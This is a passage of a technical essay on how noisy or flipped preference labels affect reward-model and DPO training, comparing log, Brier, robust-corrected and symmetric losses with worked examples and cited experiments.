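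| x for the flipped pair | θ under the log loss | θ under the Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| no flipped pair | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 1.99 |
| 76 | 0 | 1.99 |

Under the Brier loss, the most harmful flipped label is on a pair that looks much like the others, and it lowers θ by only about 0.08. Under the log loss, the harm grows with x until θ reaches zero. Moving x further out makes θ very slightly negative and then brings it back towards zero, because once θ is negative the model agrees with the flipped label, which then stops pushing θ down. *The breakdown behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the logistic regression* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves that, in general, severe outliers shrink the estimates towards zero and never drive them to infinity. For a reward model, this would mean that a few wrong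 labels on very different responses could make it nearly indifferent to a feature that people value.

Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust inference with binary data*, lists wrong labels and extreme inputs as separate dangers for logistic regression. The flipped pair at x = 10 combines them. Momozaki and Nakagawa find the same contrast between losses for ordered categories. With logistic errors, an outlier's influence on the slope is unbounded under the log loss but bounded and redescending under the power family, which includes the Brier loss.

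*A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation* (Kobayashi, 2025) seems to contradict this by proving that, in a broad class of losses, only the pseudospherical family redescends. But the theorem concerns fitting a distribution to observations that have no inputs. There, the power family's influence formula contains an average over the whole fitted distribution, and that average stays the same however extreme the outlier is. For preference labels, the average covers only the two possible labels of the outlying pair, and it vanishes as the model becomes certain about that pair.

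Real reward models have a counterpart of x. The last step in computing a reward usually multiplies a vector representing the response by learned weights. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that, under the log loss, the gradient for these weights has size (1 − p) times the distance between the two responses' vectors. They also derive an upper limit on the gradient for the rest of the network, which is proportional to the same distance. When they grouped pairs with nearly equal margins, gradients within each group still grew with distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs were closest together and had the smallest gradients, while safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, were much further apart. By this logic, a wrong label on a safety pair like that would move the model more than a wrong label on two programs that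 differ by one bug.

Xie and colleagues respond by dividing each pair's loss by the pair's distance relative to a running average. They report gains of over 5% on RewardBench's reasoning category. They wanted to help the model learn fine distinctions, but the correction also limits leverage. In the example above, dividing each pair's log loss by x gives θ = 1.90 instead of 1.27. However, the push still doesn't fade, and the correction gives more weight to pairs of similar responses, where I expect annotators to make more mistakes.

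The Brier loss does not remove leverage when the model has no basis for favoring either response. Suppose a pair differs greatly in a second feature, and no other label gives information about that feature. The model gives both outcomes a probability of one half, so the Brier gradient weight is 0.25, and a large x multiplies it. If the pair's label is wrong, that label alone determines how the model scores the second feature. Someone choosing which labels to flip could look for such pairs.

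### When every comparison is of the same pair

The choice of proper loss makes no difference if every label compares the same two responses. If k of n labels favour response A, the average loss equals the expected loss when the true share is k/n, so every strictly proper loss is minimised at p = k/n, the observed frequency. In the table, adding a flipped label at x = 1 lowers this frequency from 88/100 to 88/101, and θ drops to 1.91 under both losses.

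The influence function shows why the Brier loss's smaller push does not help here. If the fitted probability is t, the gradient weight of a label against the majority is t²(1 − t)w(t), and the curvature of the average loss is t²(1 − t)²w(t). Dividing the gradient weight by the curvature gives 1/(1 − t), which does not depend on w. The Brier loss weakens the wrong label's push and the correct labels' resistance by the same factor.

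A redescending loss therefore protects a model from a wrong label only if the model has learned from other pairs that the label is unlikely. In the example with x = 10, the model learns from the 100 ordinary comparisons that a response with ten extra correct steps should almost always win, so the Brier loss discounts a label that conflicts with this. If a dataset contained only unrelated pairs, and the model could fit each one separately, the other pairs would provide no evidence that any label was wrong.

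### What a fading push costs

A convex loss cannot redescend, because its slope stays the same or gets steeper as the margin falls. The gradient weight at m = −10 must therefore be at least as large as at m = 0. Reid and Williamson express this constraint as bounds on the weight function w(p). For a rule with a logistic link, scaled so that w(0.5) = 1, convexity requires p · w(p) to be at least 1/8 for every p up to one half. For the scaled log loss, p · w(p) approaches 1/4 as p approaches 0.

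Up to a constant factor, the rule at the lower edge of the permitted range equals exp(−m) for positive margins and 1 − m for negative ones. It is strictly proper, and it is never steeper at a contradicted label's margin than at m = 0. With the flipped pair at x = 10, it gives θ = log 4 = 1.39, compared with 1.27 for the log loss. No convex proper loss with a logistic link can do better in this example, because convexity makes the loss at least as steep at the flipped label's margin as at the margins of the 12 ordinary minority labels. Getting much closer to 1.99 requires a non-convex loss.

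Non-convexity can make the result depend on where training starts. Reid and Williamson prove that the expected loss of a proper rule has no false minima for a single pair, but a sum over different pairs may have several. Suppose the 100 ordinary pairs come with eight flipped pairs at x = 10 instead of one. At θ = 0, the model gives every label a probability of one half. Under the Brier loss, the ordinary labels then push θ up with a total force of 19, and the flipped labels push it down with a force of 20. Gradient descent from θ = 0 settles at about −0.01, as it does under the log loss. From any start between 0.19 and 1.99, gradient descent on the Brier loss reaches 1.99, where the total loss is 18.6, compared with 27.0 at −0.01.

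The Brier loss offers little protection early in training. At a margin of zero, its gradient weight is half that of the log loss for every label, right or wrong, so the labels have the same relative influence as under the log loss. DPO starts in this position because the policy is identical to the reference policy, which makes all margins zero. The Brier loss begins to protect the model only after the correct labels have moved it far enough. *Fisher Consistent Loss Functions and Applications* recommends a class of potentially non-convex losses but acknowledges that finding their global minimum remains difficult.

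The opposite problem arises when a model is confident and wrong, because the loss depends on how strongly the model disagrees with a label, regardless of which is mistaken. Suppose a reward model has learned from AI judges to prefer long answers, and a developer then trains it on a small set of careful expert labels. If the model gives an expert's choice a probability of 0.0067, which is a margin of −5, the Brier loss produces almost no gradient to correct it. If gradient descent adjusts the margin directly, with the same small step size for both losses, raising it from −5 to 0 takes about 14 times as long under the Brier loss as under the log loss. Starting from −10, it takes about 1,000 times as long. The model may recover sooner if the expert labels include related pairs about which it is less certain, since those produce larger gradients.

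Redescending losses also use correct labels less efficiently. Suppose the true θ is 2, all labels are correct, and half the pairs have x = 1 and half x = 2. The labels at x = 2 contain useful information about θ, but the Brier loss gives them little weight. The table uses standard large-sample formulas to show how many more labels each loss needs to estimate θ as precisely as the log loss does, alongside the earlier result for one flipped pair at x = 10.

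| Loss | θ after one flip at x = 10 (1.99 without it) | Extra labels needed on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (g = 0) | 1.27 | 0% |
| Power family, g = 0.1 | 1.82 | 1% |
| Power family, g = 0.5 | 1.99 | 18% |
| Brier loss (g = 1) | 1.99 | 38% |

In this example, a small step away from the log loss brings most of the protection with almost no downside, but it may not be enough when there are many outliers. *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence* (Sugasawa and Yonekura, 2021) tested the power family on a different task, estimating the average of a bell-shaped distribution after shifting some observations by seven standard deviations. On clean data, the typical error was 8% higher with an exponent of 0.5 than with 0.1. With 15% of the observations shifted, the error with 0.1 was seven times as large as with 0.5.

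## Random flips: what every proper rule learns, and how to correct for it

A redescending loss can discount a wrong label when the model has learned from other pairs that the label is implausible. Random slips are harder to correct because they affect every kind of pair. If annotators click the wrong button on one comparison in ten, about 10% of the labels on each pair are reversed, and collecting more labels doesn't lower that share. With enough labels, a flexible model then learns the same distorted probability under the log loss, the Brier loss or any other strictly proper rule.

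### The noisy probability

Let t be the share of annotators who would prefer response A if nobody made mistakes, and suppose a slip reverses each label with probability e. A label favours A if the annotator meant A and didn't slip, or meant B and did. The observed share is therefore

t′ = (1 − e)t + e(1 − t) = e + (1 − 2e)t.

The expected penalty on the observed labels is t′ · L1(p) + (1 − t′) · L0(p). This is the expression that defines a proper loss, with t′ in place of t, so under any strictly proper loss the expected penalty is lowest only at p = t′. The argument relies only on strict propriety, so it holds whether or not the loss is bounded and however large its gradient is on a label that contradicts the prediction.

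No loss could do better from one pair's labels alone, because slips and real disagreement can produce the same observed share.

With a logistic link, a true margin M becomes the log-odds of t′:

M′ = log( ((1 − e) · exp(M) + e) / (e · exp(M) + 1 − e) ).

| True margin | Learned margin, e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
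| no limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

Random flips multiply small margins by about 1 − 2e. They shrink large margins more, because no observed share can exceed 1 − e, so no learned margin can exceed log((1 − e)/e). At a flip rate of e = 10%, the limit is log 9, or about 2.20.

As long as e is the same for every pair and below one half, a larger true margin always gives a larger learned margin, though the ratios between margins change. For example, a margin of 4 is four times a margin of 1, but only 2.6 times as large after 10% flips. This matters when a developer trains a policy with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy depends on reward gaps divided by beta. Halving beta would roughly restore the gap of 4 but make the gap of 1 equivalent to 1.55.

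### A reward model is never fully flexible

The result assumes that the model can set the probability for each pair independently. A reward model can't, because it gives each response a single number. For any three responses A, B and C, the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C.

Suppose A's true reward is 4 higher than B's, and B's is 4 higher than C's, so A's is 8 higher than C's. After 10% flips, the observed log-odds for these three pairs are 2.05, 2.05 and 2.19. No three rewards can reproduce all of these, because the first two gaps add up to 4.09. Even with unlimited labels and a very large network, the model can only approximate them, and different proper rules give different approximations. If each pair receives the same number of labels, the log loss sets the two smaller gaps at 1.57 and the Brier loss sets them at 1.91, both less than half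 the true gap. The log loss gives the lower value because the flipped labels on A and C affect it more, while the Brier loss partly discounts them.

The rules also give different results when data is limited, because a flexible model can then fit individual labeling errors instead of the long-run share of labels favoring each response.

### When some pairs attract more mistakes

Assuming a single flip rate is convenient but unrealistic. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that long responses tire annotators and so lead to more labeling errors. Unequal flip rates can put responses in the wrong order even if every rate is below one half.

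Suppose A is a long proof with a true reward of 3, B is a short answer with a reward of 1, and C is a short answer with a reward of 0. Annotators mislabel 35% of comparisons that involve the proof and 5% of the others. They compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B.

| Pair | True margin | Flip rate | Observed share | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 3 | 35% | 63.6% | 0.56 |
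| B against C | 1 | 5% | 70.8% | 0.89 |

The model ranks B above A, although A is better by 2. More labels of the same kind would only make this error more certain. Adding an equal number of direct comparisons between A and B, also with 35% flips, puts A ahead under the log loss, but only by 0.22.

Direct comparisons don't help if the errors favour one side. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a different flip rate in each direction, which changes the observed share to (1 − e0)t + e1(1 − t), where e0 is the flip rate among annotators who meant A and e1 the rate among those who meant B. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer A, but 40% of those who prefer B choose A because it comes from a famous model. With e0 = 0 and e1 = 0.4, A wins 58% of the labels.

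*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how randomly swapping the order of the two responses can merge two flip rates into one. This works if annotators favour the response on the left, because swapping puts each response there half the time. It can't remove a bias towards a particular model's answers, because that bias moves with the answer. The paper's own method does not require knowing e.

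### An experiment with swapped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) first tested whether people notice when their choices are reversed. Fifty participants compared chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. On some trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants did not object in 91% of 200 such trials, so asking annotators to explain their choices is unlikely to catch many slips.

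Wu then trained reward models with the log loss on all 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs after swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion). The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

For DeBERTa, accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%. The average margin fell much faster. In curves that Wu fitted to the results, it halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. A developer who monitors only accuracy could miss most of this change.

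The derivation predicts this pattern, though not all the numbers. Random flips preserve order, so accuracy should not fall with unlimited data, and the 4.5-point drop comes from having a limited number of noisy labels. Highly confident correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none at 50% swaps, while highly confident wrong ones did not become more common. Both results are expected if flips pull all margins towards zero.

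The formula also gives the flip rate at which a margin should halve. This is 10.5% for a true margin of 4, 19.7% for a margin of 2, and 25% for a very small one, which is the maximum. DeBERTa's margins halved at 16.3%, within this range. Gemma's halved at 32.6%, which is above the maximum even allowing for a spread of 3.2 points between training runs. Gemma's margins shrank less than they would have if the model had learned the noisy probabilities exactly, so limited training must have affected them.

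Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of HH-RLHF's original labels are wrong, and treats these mistakes as additional to the swaps. The two error rates can't simply be added, because a swap sometimes corrects an earlier mistake. If 12.5% of the original labels are wrong, swapping a random 16.3% of all labels brings the total to 24.7%, not 28.8%. This doesn't affect the halving calculation, because it compares each model with one trained on the original labels.

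Swapping labels also made the models rely more on length. The correlation between response length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Wu's summary gives a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but 0.39 is a rank correlation at 50% swaps, where the ordinary correlation was 0.15. Random swaps don't favour long answers, so the model can't have learned this preference from the labels. More likely, a weak preference for length becomes more visible as the real signal weakens.

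Wu tested how such models choose responses by having each one pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scoring the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. Picking with that clean model raised the score by 0.335, while picking with a model trained on 50% swapped labels left it about the same. The scores the corrupted model gave its own picks still rose as the number of candidates grew.

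*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that a reward model can still rank responses fairly well when many of its training labels are noisy. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% when random labels replaced a quarter of the training labels, 75.7% when they replaced half, and 72.2% when they replaced three quarters. A random label for a two-way choice is right half the time, so these replacement rates correspond to flip rates of about 12.5%, 25% and 37.5%.

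One of Wu's results contradicts the simple theory, which predicts that reversing a 95–5 preference should do far more damage than reversing a 52–48 one. Wu swapped all labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest, rather than swapping labels at random. Swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's preferences differed from those of its clean version on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin swaps and on 23% after the large-margin swaps.

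Wu suggests that close calls drive most of a reward model's learning. This is plausible for correct labels, because the log loss produces only a small gradient on a pair the model already ranks correctly. The claim fits reversed labels less well. Once the model confidently ranks an easy pair correctly, a reversed label on that pair produces a gradient about twice as large as one on a close call. If Wu's result is general, it is bad news, because annotators probably err most often on close calls.

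### Three ways to keep the log loss

If a developer knows the flip rate, the simplest remedy is to include it in the predicted probability. If p is the usual logistic probability, the model predicts that the observed label occurs with probability e + (1 − 2e)p, and the loss is

−log( e + (1 − 2e)p ).

This loss is lowest when e + (1 − 2e)p equals the observed share e + (1 − 2e)t, which means p = t, so the reward model learns the clean probability. The loss also removes the conflict between A, B and C, because gaps of 4, 4 and 8 now fit the flipped labels exactly. The argument does not depend on the logarithm, so the same error term works with the Brier loss.

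Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such a term in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed that annotators answered at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. They reasoned that people have some constant chance of error even when one clip is obviously better, whereas a plain logistic function implies that errors vanish as the reward gap grows. They tested six other changes to their method one at a time, but not the removal of this term, so their results don't show how much it helped.

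Label smoothing is more common. It treats each label as if it were only partly true:

−(1 − e) · log p − e · log(1 − p).

With DPO's margin, this is conservative DPO, or cDPO. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that it is an upper bound on the loss with an error term, but minimising the bound gives a different result from minimising that loss. Smoothing moves each label a fraction e of the way towards its opposite, which changes the average label as much as flipping the labels a second time with probability e. The model therefore learns e + (1 − 2e)t′, which is even closer to one half than the noisy probability t′.

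Smoothing can still be useful when each pair has only one label. The plain log loss would then push the margin up without limit, while smoothing stops it at log((1 − e)/e). If everyone agrees on the right answer, this limit equals the log-odds that the label is correct. Smoothing limits overconfidence, but it doesn't recover the clean probability.

Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO, or rDPO, which does recover it. Write ℓ(m) for the log loss at margin m. The corrected loss is

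( (1 − e) · ℓ(m) − e · ℓ(−m) ) / (1 − 2e).

To check the correction, take a clean label with margin m. With probability 1 − e the margin stays m, and with probability e a slip changes it to −m. On average, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel, leaving ℓ(m), the loss on the clean label. The correction works equally well for an ordinary reward model and also applies to other losses, including the Brier loss.

For the log loss, ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, so smoothing simplifies to ℓ(m) + e · m, which penalises large margins, and the robust correction simplifies to ℓ(m) − m · e/(1 − 2e), which rewards them. Developers can easily confuse the two, because an older version of the *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's popular training library, describes both as remedies for noisy labels and gives "label_smoothing" as the setting for both. The library's newer page, *DPO Trainer*, still uses that setting for the flip rate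 in the robust loss.

The next table gives the gradient weight under each method when e is 0.1. A negative weight means the loss pushes the margin down even though the label supports it.

| Method | m = 5 | m = 0 | m = −5 | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log loss | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.99 | noisy probability |
| Error term | 0.006 | 0.40 | 0.05 | clean probability |
| Label smoothing | −0.093 | 0.40 | 0.89 | noisy probability, flipped again |
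| Robust correction | 0.132 | 0.63 | 1.12 | clean probability |

The error term makes the log loss redescending. When the model's prediction strongly contradicts a label, the loss treats the label as a probable error, and its gradient shrinks toward zero. The error term therefore protects against outliers as well as random flips, but it shares the drawbacks of other non-convex losses, including slow recovery when the model is confidently wrong.

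The robust correction keeps the log loss convex, but a wrong label pushes harder than before. The correction is right only on average, because the stronger pushes from correct labels outweigh those from wrong ones. It also keeps pushing on labels that the model already predicts well. Suppose e is 0.1 and A wins 19 of 20 comparisons with B. The plain log loss settles at a margin of 2.94. Correcting the observed share gives (0.95 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.06, which is too large to be a probability, so the robust loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The loss with the error term also keeps falling here, but its push fades to nothing, while the robust loss pushes at a steady rate until something else stops it.

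### What the correction costs

Correcting for flips makes the estimate noisier. For a given clean label, the variance of the robust loss is

e(1 − e) · m² / (1 − 2e)².

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that omitting the division by 1 − 2e, which doesn't change the best-fitting model, keeps the variance bounded. But it also shrinks the signal by the factor 1 − 2e, so the noise-to-signal ratio still grows without limit as e approaches one half.

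They also bound the error of the fitted parameters. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. For policies whose scores are linear in a set of features that the data covers well, reaching a given quality therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as with clean data. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

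Changing the loss function can't avoid this problem, because flips reduce the information each label carries about the margin. That information falls by the same factor for pairs near 50–50, and by more for lopsided pairs. With 10% flips, raising the true margin from 4 to 5 moves the observed share only from 88.6% to 89.5%, and estimating a margin of 4 to a given precision takes nine times as many labels as it would without flips.

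Results for these corrections differ between experiments at high flip rates. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. Training on clean labels gave a score of 0.99. With the flipped labels, plain DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. When they trained a reward model and then optimised a policy against it, the plain loss scored 0.78, smoothing 0.87 and the robust correction 0.94. The task suited a method that stretches margins, because a sentiment model had supplied the clean labels and there was no real disagreement for the correction to exaggerate.

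Results on broader preference data are less encouraging. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trained three-billion-parameter reward models on several datasets with randomly flipped labels. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Flipped labels | Plain log loss | Label smoothing | Robust correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.0% |
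| 40% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 62.3% |

At a 20% flip rate, the two methods did equally well even though they move margins in opposite directions. Accuracy depends only on how responses are ordered, and neither method changes that order in the long run, so these gains come from how the losses behave in finite training. They don't show that either method recovered the clean probabilities. At 40%, both methods did worse than no correction. A likely reason for the robust loss is that it needs 25 times as many labels at that flip rate.

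### Guessing the flip rate

Developers rarely know the true flip rate e. If they assume a rate g, the error term and the robust correction both give a fitted probability of (t′ − g)/(1 − 2g). The next table uses e = 0.1.

| Method | True margin 1 | True margin 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.78 | 2.05 |
| Smoothing with 0.1 | 0.61 | 1.44 |
| Error term or robust, g = 0.05 | 0.87 | 2.56 |
| Error term or robust, g = 0.1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
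| Error term or robust, g = 0.15 | 1.18 | no limit |

Overestimating the flip rate g is more dangerous than underestimating it. An estimate that is too low leaves some compression, but with one that is too high, any pair whose observed share exceeds 1 − g gets an unlimited margin. Overestimating also erases minority preferences, because if nobody makes mistakes but one person in ten prefers B, a developer who assumes 10% flips will train the model to treat A as everyone's choice. Since inflated rewards can make a policy worse, a cautious developer should use a value near the low end of the plausible range. Agreement between annotators gives only an upper bound on the flip rate.

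Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing e by cross-validation. On HH-RLHF they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy. With e set to 0.1, rDPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. But accuracy is a poor guide to the flip rate, because with a flexible model and enough labels, every guess below one half ranks the responses in the same order, provided the margins stay finite. It is better to use a proper score to measure how well e + (1 − 2e)p predicts held-out labels. This can work because the reward model has to fit many connected pairs. If A beats B easily and B beats C easily, but A still loses to C 10% of the time, random flips are a likely explanation. Labels on pairs with an indisputable answer would provide more direct evidence.

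### A separate flip rate for each pair

If some pairs are mislabelled more often than others, a single e over-corrects some and under-corrects the rest. Xu and colleagues tested this by using a logistic model to mark pairs as error-prone, based on the responses' lengths, the predictability of their wording and the gap between their rewards. They then reversed the labels on the marked pairs, so the flip rate there was effectively 100%. The table shows the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preference judgements.

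| Reversed labels | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

At a 40% flip rate, rDPO did worse than chance, while the performance of Xu and colleagues' own method, FA-DPO, barely dropped. FA-DPO uses the error term but gives each pair its own flip rate, which a small logistic model predicts from features of the two responses. If the predicted rate is above one half, training pushes the margin against the label. They prove that the method recovers the clean preferences if the predicted rates are right.

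That condition is hard to meet because the labels on a pair show only the observed share, which depends on both the flip rate and the true preference. FA-DPO can separate the two only by assuming that flip rates follow a simple pattern. They did in the experiment with reversed labels, because a logistic model determined which labels were reversed. Even when FA-DPO could use only length features, its estimates had a correlation of 0.935 with the actual flip probabilities. With real annotators, a model of this kind could treat a genuine dislike of long answers as carelessness and train the policy to write longer ones.

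Other methods estimate how likely each label is to be wrong by comparing it with what the model has learned so far. *RE-PO* does this with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the reliability of labels and refitting the model. When *PLC-DPO* (2026) was tested with 20% of labels flipped at random, its average estimated flip probability was 0.47 for the flipped labels and 0.20 for the others. Given one flipped and one unflipped label, it assigned the higher probability to the flipped one about 73% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that corrections based on estimated flip rates can be brittle for reward models. *CleanRM* (2026), which deals with likes and clicks on single responses, supplements the noisy feedback with a small amount of clean feedback. Even a few hundred carefully checked labels would give a developer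 a way to tell an unpopular opinion from a mistake, which noisy labels alone can't provide.

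## Losses that keep the ranking and give up the probability

Unlike the error term, label smoothing and the robust correction, symmetric losses don't require a guess at the flip rate. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K for every margin m. The best model under such a loss is the same with 40% random flips as with none, but the model can't learn whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer a response.

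The table compares three symmetric losses with the log loss. The sigmoid loss is the absolute error, 1 − p, with a logistic link.

| Loss | Formula | K | Gradient weight at m = 3 | at m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(m)) | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Ramp | (1 − m)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 − m | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Log (not symmetric) | log(1 + exp(−m)) | none | 0.047 | 0.953 |

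### Why random flips cancel out

With a flip rate of e, a clean label with margin m has an average loss of

(1 − e) · ℓ(m) + e · ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2e) · ℓ(m) + eK,

because ℓ(−m) = K − ℓ(m). Over a whole dataset, the expected loss on the flipped labels is 1 − 2e times the loss on the clean ones, plus a constant. If e is below one half, any model that beats another on clean labels also beats it on flipped ones, so both sets of labels have the same minimiser. If e varies between pairs, each pair gets its own factor 1 − 2e, and the minimiser can change.

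Symmetric losses have an advantage over proper ones because the proof doesn't require a flexible model. Suppose the true rewards are 8.5 for A, 8 for B, 4 for D and 0 for C. Annotators compare A with C, B with D and D with C, but hardly ever A with B, and 10% of labels are flipped. Any strictly proper loss then puts A about 2.20 above C and B about 4.09 above C, which wrongly ranks B well ahead of A. More labels in the same proportions would not fix this. The sigmoid loss approaches its lowest value only when every compared pair is in the right order, including A and B, although training might take a long time to get there.

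The same substitution shows why a symmetric loss can't be strictly proper. If a share t of annotators prefers A, the expected loss is

t · ℓ(m) + (1 − t) · ℓ(−m) = (2t − 1) · ℓ(m) + (1 − t)K.

For any t above one half, the best margin is wherever ℓ is lowest. That is an infinite margin for the sigmoid and unhinged losses, and any margin of 1 or more for the ramp loss. Random flips multiply 2t − 1 by 1 − 2e, which changes the size of the majority but not the sign of 2t − 1, so the best margin stays the same and the loss tolerates the flips.

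The gradients lead to the same conclusion. Differentiating ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K shows that the loss has the same slope at m and −m, so a label pushes the margin equally hard whether or not the model agrees with it. If A wins 90 of 100 comparisons with B, 90 labels push A's margin over B up and only 10 push it down, so the margin keeps growing as long as the slope is nonzero. Under the log loss, the 10 labels push harder as the margin grows, and they balance the other 90 when it reaches log 9.

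A convex symmetric loss must be a straight line. Its slope never falls as m rises, because the loss is convex, and is equal at m and −m, because the loss is symmetric, so the slope must be constant. The unhinged loss is therefore the only convex symmetric loss, up to rescaling and adding constants.

### The case against convex losses

The unhinged loss was a reply to a well-known negative result. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2008), Long and Servedio considered losses that are convex and smooth, never increase with the margin, slope downwards at zero and approach zero for large margins. The log loss meets these conditions. For every such loss and every flip rate between 0 and one half, they constructed a small dataset that a linear model can classify perfectly. When the labels are randomly flipped at that rate, the linear model that minimizes the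 loss gets half the examples wrong.

The journal version, *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010), uses four examples with two features. The table presents them as preference pairs. The reward is *a* times the number of correct steps plus *b* times the number of paragraphs, and each figure in the table is the better response's count minus the other's.

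| Pair | Extra correct steps | Extra paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |

A model that rewards correct steps and ignores length gets all four pairs right. But with 10% flips and unlimited labels, the log loss gives a = 0.088 and b = 0.182, so a paragraph adds about as much reward as two correct steps, and the model gets pairs 2 and 3 wrong. The flipped labels on pair 1 each add about 30a to the loss, which keeps a small. The model then relies on length to fit the other pairs, where pair 4 outweighs pairs 2 and 3. The same leverage let one flipped label on a very different pair shrink the value of a correct step.

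The Brier loss with a logistic link isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it. On these four pairs, gradient descent on the Brier loss, starting from a = b = 0 with small steps, reaches a = 2.20 and b = 0, which ranks every pair correctly. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports results on a larger version of the problem, where a simple majority vote over 21 features is the best rule. Flipping 10% of the labels severely degraded both AdaBoost and LogitBoost, the boosting method based on the log loss.

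Researchers disagree about what the theorem means. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects papers that cite it as a result about convex losses in general, including one that states that "any convex potential loss is not robust to uniform or symmetric label noise". Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the linear model instead. Long and Servedio had already explained why their result doesn't contradict proofs that boosting works with flexible models. A flexible model can make every prediction with the same modest confidence, so no flipped label adds much more to the loss than another. In the example, it would give the better response a probability of 0.9 on all four pairs.

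A neural reward model learns its own features and is much closer to the flexible case, so I would not treat the theorem as a reason to abandon the log loss. But the example with A, B, C and D shows that restricting the model to one number per response can produce a wrong ranking under any proper loss, convex or not.

### The unhinged reply and its limits

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) points out that the theorem doesn't apply to the unhinged loss, because that loss has no lower bound. For a linear model with a cap on the size of its weights, the weights that minimize the loss are proportional to the sum of the feature differences. Here that sum is 33 for correct steps and 3 for paragraphs, and the resulting weights rank all four pairs correctly. On average, random flips shorten this sum but don't change its direction.

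Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, replied that a method can be robust to noise and still be inaccurate. In a preference version of their counterexample, the better response has 20 more correct steps in one pair, one more correct step and 20 more paragraphs in another, and one more correct step but two fewer paragraphs in each of the other two. No labels are flipped. The model weights each feature by the sum of its differences across the pairs, which is 23 for steps and 16 for paragraphs, so it scores each of the last two pairs at 23 − 32 = −9 and gets half the dataset wrong. A model that counted only correct steps would get every pair right. The unhinged loss rewards widening an already positive margin as much as correcting a mistake, so the first two pairs dominate. With flips, the model would still get half the pairs wrong, which technically satisfies the definition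 of robustness. Long and Servedio add that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that a strong penalty on the squared size of the weights makes most standard convex losses behave like the unhinged loss. The penalty keeps margins near zero, where any smooth loss is nearly a straight line. This suggests that the log loss should also tolerate random flips fairly well early in training, before margins have grown. Stopping early doesn't guarantee this protection, since Long and Servedio's 2010 theorem also covers boosting with early stopping.

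### Is a correct ranking enough?

Nishimori and colleagues apply the sigmoid and ramp losses to DPO's margin in a method they call SymPO. They argue that a developer doesn't need probabilities, because a correct ranking is enough to improve the policy.

Their lemma on merging two flip rates gives the combined rate as s · e1 + (1 − s) · e2, where s is the share of pairs in which annotators truly prefer the first response listed, e1 is the flip rate on those pairs and e2 is the rate on the rest. For example, the combined rate is 10% when s = 0.8, e1 = 0 and e2 = 0.5.

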